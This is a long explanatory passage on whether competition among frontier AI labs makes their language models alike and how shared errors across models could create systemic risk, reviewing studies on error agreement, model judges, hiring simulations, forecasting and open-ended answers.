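# Why competition may push frontier AI labs toward similar models, and what this means for systemic risk

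## What it means for models to behave alike

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their main products are large language models, programs that reply to text with text and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. These companies compete for the same customers and appear on the same public rankings. This competition may make their models more alike, which may create systemic risk, the risk that many users or institutions suffer harm together because their systems fail in linked ways.

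A lab makes a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing and code. Post-training is everything after that. People rate the model's answers, experts write examples for it to copy, and it practises on tasks that a program can score. The lab adjusts the model towards whatever is rated or scored well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability improvements come increasingly from post-training. It is also where a lab most directly chooses what to reward, so if competition changes how models behave, post-training is a likely place for it to happen.

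### Five meanings of convergence

People who write that models are "converging" may mean any of five things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

In the simplest sense, two models behave alike when they have the same *performance level*, meaning they do about equally well overall. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Astra scored 59% and Fable 52%. Astra also produced about a third as many tokens (small chunks of text) to reach its overall score, 27,000 per task compared with Fable's 78,000.

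A *capability profile* is a model's pattern of relative strengths and weaknesses, apart from its overall level. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) treats a model's scores across categories as an arrow and compares only the directions of two models' arrows. A model that scores 40 in maths and 20 in writing therefore has the same profile as one that scores 80 and 40. For real ratings, the paper uses a slightly different method. It takes data from LM Arena, a public ranking that turns people's votes between two models' answers into ratings, and finds the profile by subtracting each developer's overall strength and each category's general difficulty. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were in a different cluster. Of 104 combinations of developer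 and category, 29 stayed a relative strength or stayed a relative weakness in every quarter. The other 75 did not, so much of a lab's apparent profile at any one time may be noise or temporary.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows a similar pattern in ordinary benchmarks. One general dimension accounted for about half the variation in scores. A second, barely distinguishable from noise, had Claude models at one end (good at long computer tasks, weaker at vision and maths) and OpenAI's at the other. The models at both ends date from 2025 or earlier, so these particular strengths may well have changed since.

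Models may also share *default answers and style*, meaning what they write when the prompt leaves them free to choose. A request for a character's name or a short story has no wrong answer, but two models may still respond in much the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Wenger and Kenett on creative tasks, in which different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's answers did. Models with different styles can also make the same error. For example, a curt model and a chatty one could both give the same wrong dose of a medicine.

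Models have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Models with equal scores may or may not have correlated errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 50% accuracy may fail on completely different items. Real pairs fall between complete overlap and none. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with accuracy above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions.

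In the same paper, eight models regraded pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using human graders' scores. Models can therefore disagree a good deal with one another and still be wrong in the same direction, though some of the shortfall here could be noise. In a simulation by Yang and Wang, random labelling mistakes alone shrank a true effect of 1.0 to about 0.62.

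The fifth meaning, that many users may depend on *one supplier*, concerns users more than models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its other models remained available. Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later. Every customer of the two models lost them on the same day, for a reason unrelated to whether rival models behaved like them.

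Suppliers can themselves depend on the same supplier. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) describes a failure of about five and a half hours at Cloudflare, a company whose network delivers roughly a fifth of the world's websites. ChatGPT and Claude were both disrupted because their traffic ran through Cloudflare. However, timing alone is weak evidence of a common cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure problem at Anthropic and an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, and notes that public information had not confirmed a common cause.

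Researchers use *monoculture* to mean that many decisions depend on one model, or on models similar enough to act as one. The term covers both dependence on one supplier and similarity between suppliers' models, which call for different remedies. A contract with a second lab would have protected a business in June 2026, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that both labs' models make.

### Counting shared errors

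Correlated errors matter most for systemic risk, and counting shared mistakes can reveal them. If two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 questions (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the three wrong options on each question are equally likely to be chosen, the models should give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or about 1.3 questions. Another pair with the same scores might both be wrong on 12 questions and give the same wrong answer on 7 of them, well above what independent mistakes would produce.

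| Out of 100 questions | Independent pair | Correlated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 7 |

A leaderboard would show four models tied at 80. Kim and colleagues measure *error agreement*, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For the correlated pair it is 7 out of 12, or 58%, against a baseline of 33%. Kim and colleagues found a similar average, 60%, across pairs of 71 real models on one leaderboard. The percentage should appear with the raw count, because two models that were both wrong on only one question would score 100% if they gave the same wrong answer.

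The effect is clearest when someone uses one model to check the other. Of the first model's 20 mistakes, an independent checker would get 16 right and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3. The correlated checker gets 8 right and gives the same wrong answer on 7. The correlated pair disagrees on 21 of the 100 questions, which is within the range Yang and Wang reported for strong models, while an independent pair would disagree on about 35. Two models can therefore disagree on a fifth of all questions and still make heavily correlated errors.

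Other measures put the whole comparison into one number. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency*, which takes the observed rate at which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the rate that chance would produce, and divides by the most that could remain:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the correlated pair, the observed rate is 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84 and the expected rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so k = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. An independent pair scores 0. This formula counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which makes it a poor fit for the concern that everyone receives the same bad advice. Goel and colleagues therefore count only identical answers as agreement. Observed agreement falls to 0.79, expected agreement falls to 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, and the result is about 0.39. Their full measure also uses the probability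 each model assigns to every option, so two models with probabilities just above and just below 50% do not look like opposites.

These corrections have limits. Error consistency is undefined when neither model makes a mistake, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a gap between two models' accuracies lowers its maximum value. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80, and the weaker model repeats all 5 of the stronger model's mistakes. Their errors overlap as much as possible, but k is only 0.35. Comparisons therefore need care when one model is much stronger than the other, or on tests where the best models get nearly everything right.

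A larger difficulty is that the independent baseline assumes all questions are equally hard. Suppose both models always answer 60 easy questions correctly and get each of the other 40 right half the time. Both still score 80, but they will now both be wrong on about 10 questions, simply because the same questions are hard for both. Compared with that, 12 joint errors look unremarkable. Seven identical wrong answers still exceed the roughly 3.3 expected by chance, though one tempting wrong option per question could explain the excess. A hospital that relies on both models has the same problem whatever the explanation, but the explanation is central to judging whether competition made the models alike.

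All of these error counts also need an answer key or some other independent standard. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines four systems that read companies' annual filings for debt covenants, the conditions that lenders attach to loans. The outputs alone can't distinguish an error that all four systems make from a correct answer. A standard statistical method for rating annotators without a key estimated that each system found 87% to 93% of true cases and correctly ruled out 98% to 99% of the rest. The same outputs would have produced the same estimates even if all four systems had been wrong together on some filings. Most people who ask a second model for a second opinion also have no answer key, so agreement between the models may be very weak evidence that the answer is right.

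### The argument in five claims

The case that competition between labs raises systemic risk needs all of the following:

1. Models from rival labs are alike, above all in their errors.
2. Competition rewards likeness, so that a lab gains more by matching its rivals than by differing from them.
3. Labs respond to that reward, and their models end up more alike than they would otherwise have been.
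4. Likeness makes failures coincide in actual use, across many users and institutions.
5. The harm from coinciding failures outweighs the benefits of likeness.

Even if all the claims about competition in this list are wrong, models that learned the same errors from the same internet text would still fail together. The remedy would be different, because redesigning leaderboards would do little about errors that come from the text.

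Raman and colleagues analyse a simplified contest in which each developer invests to raise its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its model's answer beats a rival's. They prove that when developers are equally good at turning investment into each capability, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same capability profile. When their advantages differ enough, they can specialise instead. These proofs describe incentives under stated assumptions, not how developers actually respond to those incentives. The LM Arena data in the same paper show top models drawing closer in performance, but Raman and colleagues state that they have not established that evaluation causes this.

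Epoch AI also asks why scores on very different tests rise together. One underlying ability may drive them all, or the abilities may be unrelated and labs may pay to improve each separately because customers want them all. Competition would shape models much more in the second case, but benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the second explanation because of the Claude pattern, but calls that evidence weak.

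Two models can miss the same exam question without harming anyone. Shared failures cause harm on a large scale only when many users bring similar problems to similar models and act on the answers without a good independent check. Hiring comes close to meeting these conditions because firms often screen the same applicants. If their models share a mistaken judgement about one person, every firm may reject that person, an outcome researchers call *systemic exclusion*.

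However, Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture in hiring can benefit applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and those who receive offers have more choice about where to work. A few applicants may still get no interviews. Whether the average gain justifies excluding them depends on how much weight their interests should get, and better measurements of model similarity will not settle that.

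## How alike current models are

The first of the five claims is that rival labs' models are alike. Researchers have tested it with exam questions, forecasts, ratings and requests that have no right answer, and most found a lot of similarity. Whether the models are more similar than we should expect depends on the baseline, which is how often models with nothing in common would agree anyway. Two of the best-known results shrank when other researchers used a stricter baseline, and a third has no suitable baseline.

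### Shared wrong answers

The largest of these studies, by Kim and colleagues, used two leaderboards that record every model's answer to every question. HELM, run by Stanford University, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. A leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, covered 349 models and 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. The 60% error agreement mentioned earlier comes from HELM, where choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. On both leaderboards, more than 97% of pairs of models agreed more often than random choice would produce.

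Some models give similar answers because they are closely related. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently an extension of the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from a company called Writer, agreed even more closely. Both got about 22% of all questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, but agreement that close is hard to explain unless both are built on the same underlying model.

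Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the contributions of several factors to error agreement. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's error agreement on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their estimated error agreement was higher than an average pair's by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. If this holds generally, the models that people most want to use are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

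However, the random baseline treats all wrong options as equally tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, went back to the same two leaderboards with a baseline that does not. (Garg also worked on the original study.) They borrowed a method from the design of school exams, which estimates the chance that a model handles an item correctly:

P(correct) = Φ(a·θ + d)

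Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Each item is one answer option, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predictions from the models' actual responses and checked whether the differences still correlated. The correlations fell sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

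This doesn't prove that the similarity was never there. The method estimates how hard each item is from the same models' answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, it counts those items as hard and finds no remaining correlation. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated, which is implausible for models from one company. Their correlation appeared only as Jo and colleagues added other labs' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent. For HELM, they can't tell whether the similarity is absent or the method hides it. A difficulty estimate that doesn't rely on the models' answers, such as how often people choose each wrong option, would help.

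Mistakes in answer keys may also help explain the link with accuracy. When two strong models both give the right answer to a question with a faulty key, the leaderboard counts a shared error. The fewer real errors the models make, the larger the share of counted errors that come from faulty keys.

Yang and Wang found that strong models disagree on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and on 17% to 32% of GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. That much disagreement is compatible with many shared errors, because independent models would usually disagree more. On ten-option questions, two independent models would differ on about 50% if each were right 70% of the time, and on about 36% if each were right 80% of the time. The tested models still differ often enough for the choice of model to matter.

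### Models as judges and recruiters

Kim and colleagues also tested two uses of models in which shared errors could do damage. In one, they used a model as a judge, grading other models against its answers instead of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. A lab or buyer that uses one model to score others will therefore get a ranking that partly measures how similar each model is to the judge.

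In the other test, 20 models scored 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues used the scores to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the 20th power) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Random ranking is an odd standard for a recruiter, though, because some applicants are unsuited to the job and 20 good recruiters working separately would all turn them down. Comparing markets with different mixes of models is more useful. Firms that all used one model shut out many more people than firms that used a mixture. Firms that used the newest models from five companies shut out only slightly more than firms that picked models at random. Using several suppliers therefore helped a good deal,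 even though their models were correlated.

In a second simulation, every firm had one vacancy. The best-qualified applicants were most likely to find a job when firms used the newest models, which were more accurate than randomly chosen models but also more alike. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety in this simulation. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

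### Forecasting errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and concluded that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a 70% forecast of something that never happened is an error of +0.7. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. The other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74.

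These numbers are much less striking than they look, because the same outcome is inside both errors. Suppose one forecaster says 40% to every question and another says 60%. They disagree every time. When the answer is yes, their errors are −0.6 and −0.4, and when it is no, they are +0.4 and +0.6. The errors move together perfectly, so the correlation is exactly 1. For any two forecasts A and B and outcome Y:

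cov(A − Y, B − Y) = cov(A, B) − cov(A, Y) − cov(B, Y) + var(Y)

Covariance (cov) measures how much two quantities move together, and variance (var) measures how much one quantity varies. If two forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the first three terms are zero, but var(Y) remains. More skilled forecasts reduce the problem because they move with the outcome, so the two middle terms subtract from the total.

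Removing it takes a lot of skill, however. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters always say either 75% or 25%. Each is on the right side three times in four, and their mistakes are independent. Their errors average −0.375 when the answer is yes and +0.375 when it is no, which gives a covariance of about 0.141. The variance of each forecaster's errors is 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.75. That variance is also each forecaster's average squared error, or Brier score, and is close to the models' scores of 0.16 to 0.18. If the forecasters said 80% or 20% and were on the right side 80% of the time, the Brier score would be 0.16 and the correlation 0.64.

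So independent forecasters about as good as these models could have error correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.75, and higher ones if yes and no were not evenly split. This is only a rough guide, because the models were less well calibrated than the imaginary forecasters. But it leaves little of the observed correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 to be explained by similarity between the models. Forecasters whose errors are this correlated can also still be more accurate together than alone. A majority vote among three of the independent forecasters, each right 75% of the time, would be right 84% of the time.

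Spiro does not correct for the shared outcome. One check in the paper drops 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with great confidence, since the models may have seen the outcomes in training, and the average correlation stays at 0.78. But on the remaining questions the models score 0.21 to 0.25, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so the shared outcome matters even more there. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters comes from earlier research, not from individual forecasters on these 568 questions. It would be easy to run a fairer test by calculating the correlation separately for the questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no. The outcome is constant within each group, so it could not contribute to the correlation.

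### Ratings and classifications

People also use models to rate things that have no agreed answer. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) gave 16 models transcripts of maths lessons from American primary schools and asked them to rate seven aspects of the teaching. The models' ratings were much closer to one another than to those of trained human observers. The models' ratings were also often negatively related to how much the pupils went on to learn. Combining the ratings made this worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous verdicts. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting pupils' progress.

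The comparison with human observers is flawed because the humans watched videos and the models only read transcripts. Any two raters who can't see the classroom will miss the same things, so some of the similarity between the models comes from their input. The practical warning still applies, because a school that used these models would probably give them transcripts too.

Yang and Wang found far less agreement on a different task. They had eight models classify fragments of Russian state television news, to test an earlier finding that the channel tends to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news. The original study used human coders and estimated the effect at 0.24. Some models reproduced it, but two of the eight, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the opposite sign, so a researcher who used only one model could have published either conclusion. Gemma and OpenAI's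 gpt-oss-120b disagreed on half of all fragments.

The ambiguity of the task may explain part of the difference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether two human coders agreed about them, then compared 13 models with a third coder. In studies with fairly reliable human coding, the models agreed with the third coder about 89% of the time on the clear texts and 66% on the disputed ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the disputed texts. So when two models disagree about a case, people may well disagree about it too, and a user could reasonably send it to a person. Agreement between models is much less informative, as Hardy and Kim's results show.

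### Requests with no right answer

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on open-ended requests. It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and had each model answer 100 requests based on real users' messages 50 times each. They used software to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about related things. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

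Answers to unrelated requests are a very weak baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than, for example, a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the atmosphere. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the original team's data from 43 models to compare pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. Half of these pairs had similarity scores above about 0.7. The share above 0.8, the level that the original study treats as a sign of convergence, was 20% when a language model sorted the pairs by idea and 32% when clustering software did.

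Some of the effect survived. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the surviving effect is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two different ideas also score about 0.71. High embedding similarity between rival models' answers is therefore weak evidence that the answers express the same idea.

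The original paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the answers directly, 90% of the responses Jiang and colleagues had collected used the river and 3% used weaving. In a newer set of 15 models, the figures were 80% and 14%. The correction makes the models look more alike on this request, since one idea dominates instead of two. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say whether 80% is unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid participants online, but abandoned the results because they suspected language models had written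 most of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts exact matches between answers instead of using embeddings, and it offers a partial human baseline. Its October version gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95% of answers about trees, and hammer made up 95% of answers about tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Answers from the 87 models made by larger companies were at least as concentrated as those from the whole group, so small or obscure models did not cause the concentration.

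Word frequency explains little of this. If models chose among the answers in proportion to how common each word is, the top answer would take about 12% on average, but it took 63%. Asking for a single word doesn't explain it either, at least for the strongest favourites, because oak still came first in 95% of replies without that instruction. Models that avoid the favourite tend to share a second choice. Of the condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

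For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with earlier surveys of people. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them, and the most common answer averaged 69% for models against 36% for people. Oak was the first tree for 31% of people. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh took the first. Pooling eight answers from each model also mixes each model's repetition with similarity between models, but the gap was somewhat wider (75% against 34%) when Parikh gave each model a single vote in 14 categories. This is the best evidence here that different models make the same free choices more often than people do. It covers only one-word answers, and a shared tendency to name oak is harmless, so it is unclear how far the result extends to business plans or medical advice.

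### What still distinguishes models

Models differ more in how they write than in what they write about. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 mostly small models on 279 open-ended requests, with 25 separate measures of content and form. For each measure they calculated three average distances: between two answers from the same model (within), between answers from different models (between), and between answers drawn at random across all requests (random). They combined them as follows:

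N = (random − between) / (random − within)

An N of 1 means another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and an N of 0 means it is no closer than a random answer.

| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Overlap of exact phrases | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
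| How the answer opens | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| How the answer closes | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues sum this up as models saying similar things in different words. The 0.91 for meaning needs the same caution as the original hivemind result, because most random pairs answer different requests and are bound to be far apart. In raw distance, two models' answers differ in meaning about 74% more than two answers from one model. Embeddings are also a mediocre guide to what readers notice. People's ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning had a correlation of 0.42 with the embedding score and 0.61 with the sentence-by-sentence measure. Their ratings of similarity in form had no clear relation to the embedding score.

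Openings and closings are distinctive enough that they could help someone guess which model wrote a text, and even single words give some clue. In Parikh's census, 56 of 93 models had a relative from the same family as their nearest neighbour, compared with about 43 expected by chance, because relatives share particular rare answers. Parikh also cites work that recovered known model families from one-token answers to trivial prompts. Some models also consistently give answers of their own. Claude Fable 5 answered gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese and mango all eight times it was asked for a fruit.

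Models' values may be less distinctive. Parikh cites a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on which models rank options almost identically when forced to choose between them. But models with closely matching overall rankings could still disagree sharply on a few hard cases, which are the ones where two values conflict.

Models that differ in these stylistic signatures can still make the same mistake, and someone who consults two of them may confuse a difference in style with an independent opinion.

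### Whether models are growing more alike

If competition pushes labs towards similar models, we might expect their models to grow more alike over time. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from 2024 to 2026. Of the 21 measures with a clear change, 14 showed the families moving apart. The distance between closings rose by 169% and the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by about 10%. Embedding distances between families fell by 10%, a kind of result that people cite as convergence. Over the same period, each model's own answers became more repetitive on most measures. The models also changed in size and design between releases, so these trends can't be attributed to any one cause.

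The results of the one-word census are also mixed. Parikh scores each model by how unlikely its answers are given the other models' answers. Scores are in bits, and each extra bit means the answers are half as likely. The GPT series became more conventional, falling from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and so did Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's scores also fell, reaching 1.00 with Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models, but some later releases were less conventional (Sonnet 5.5 scores 1.98). Comparing only models of a similar size class, Parikh found no clear trend across the companies as a whole.

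Much of the other evidence is about models that labs have since replaced:

| Behaviour | Result | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in exams (Kim and colleagues) | Alike, but question difficulty may explain much of it | Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet of October 2024 |
| Forecasting errors (Spiro) | Unclear without a correction for the outcome | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Ideas in open answers (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Often one dominant idea, with no human comparison | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
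| One-word choices (Parikh) | More alike than people's choices | GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 |
| Wording, openings and closings (Qiu and colleagues) | Clearly different | Small models of 2026, such as GPT-5.4 Nano |

The evidence on wrong answers matters most for systemic risk, but it is among the oldest. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which suggests that today's much stronger models would share an even larger fraction. This extrapolates well beyond the models they studied, and hard questions and faulty answer keys may partly explain the pattern. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them could fail together on fewer questions even as a larger share of their errors is identical.

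## Causes of similarity that do not depend on competition

Rival labs' models would have much in common even without competition. Competition can explain only the similarity beyond that baseline. Models that answer a question correctly will agree, and some mistakes are easy for any model to make. Labs also train on much of the same text and use similar designs and training methods, which could make their models alike.

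### Right answers and tempting wrong ones

Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them, because their mistakes can cover at most 20%. As models become more accurate, their answers become more alike, even if the models don't become more alike in any other way. This is why Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

Models can also give the same wrong answers because exam writers design wrong options to mislead people, and those options mislead models too. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that even small models, when wrong, chose the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice among three wrong options. On hard questions from professional finance exams, *FinExam-10K* (2026) found that a single option typically drew 92% of the models'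 wrong answers, compared with about 60% if they had chosen at random. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, and on one of them all 37 gave the same wrong answer. A faulty answer key is an obvious possible explanation for such complete agreement.

When some questions are harder than others, tempting wrong options can account for much of the overlap between models' errors. In the earlier example, the correlated pair gave 7 identical wrong answers. Uneven difficulty alone would produce about 3.3, a third of the 10 questions that both models would get wrong. If some wrong options are also tempting enough that the models choose the same one 70% of the time when both are wrong, the expected number rises to 7 (10 × 0.7), which accounts for all the overlap without competition.

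Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and corrected for tempting wrong options on each question. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. After this correction, some pairs still shared more wrong answers than others, and these pairs also tended to structure their answers to unrelated open-ended requests in similar ways. The relationship was modest (a rank correlation of about 0.22, holding accuracy and similarity of meaning constant), but tempting options can't easily explain it because they affect every pair.

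But like Jo and colleagues' method, this correction can't detect a misconception that all the models share, because it can only show whether two models are more alike than models usually are.

### Shared text and training methods

A shared misconception could easily come from shared text. In pretraining, the lab adjusts the model to lower the average of

−log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The lowest possible average comes from matching the frequencies in the text. If 30% of comparable sentences beginning "time is a" continue with "river", the best prediction is a 30% chance of "river". Two labs with the same text and enough computing power would therefore approach the same probabilities, even with quite different designs, and would learn the same errors. But this predicts only shared preferences, not repetition, because both models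 would still say something other than "river" 70% of the time.

Frontier labs mostly keep their training text secret, so outsiders have to infer how much of it overlaps. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four rival labs about 300 writing systems. All four models overestimated and underestimated the same features by similar amounts, and the paper infers a common source in the training text. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the paper acknowledges that its method is partly circular, and any skew in its reference data would also make all four models look wrong in the same direction.

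A direct test of whether shared training text makes models similar would change the text and hold everything else constant. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes two models suited to this: one trained only on English text written before 1931, and a twin with the same design and amount of training computation but trained on modern text. *Introducing talkie* reports that the model trained on older text scores lower on standard tests. A more informative comparison here would be whether the pre-1931 model's wrong answers match those of other models less often than its twin's do.

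The effect of design is also hard to separate from that of training text. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points to a pair's error agreement, after accounting for company and accuracy. But open models with the same architecture often descend from the same trained model, so they also share its training text. Tieman and Markou suspect that common data, architectures and training pipelines explain why their 38 models, from 20 providers, varied so little. They call this an intuition and did not test it.

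### Whether capable models represent the world alike

A more ambitious explanation is that capability itself makes models alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". A model's *representation* of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally when processing it. Pictures and text record the same world, so a model that learns enough from either should, on this view, organise its representations in the same way. If that is right, every lab that succeeds will build roughly the same model, whether or not it has competitors.

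The original evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched the vision models more closely.

Two later studies weakened this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the data are unrelated. Larger models represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which inflates the scores, and they have more layers from which a researcher can pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images to measure the scores chance alone would produce, then corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation between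 similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure.

That surviving result is quite coarse, because the vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on detail. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour test with many more images to choose from. The average overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 images to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a car may be any other car, but in a large one the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Overlap had increased as language models got stronger, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

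These studies compare vision models with language models, and two language models probably have more in common. But even if the hypothesis were confirmed, it would mainly predict shared correct answers, because a model's errors should disappear as it converges on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a weaker reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever they observe. The hypothesis predicts shared errors only on this reading, since models that observed the same mistaken text would repeat its mistakes, and the cause would again be shared text.

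### How much is present before post-training

If pretraining causes most of the similarity, it should already be visible in base models, which have not gone through post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) looked for similarity in base models in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* and concluded that post-training reveals and amplifies it but does not introduce it.

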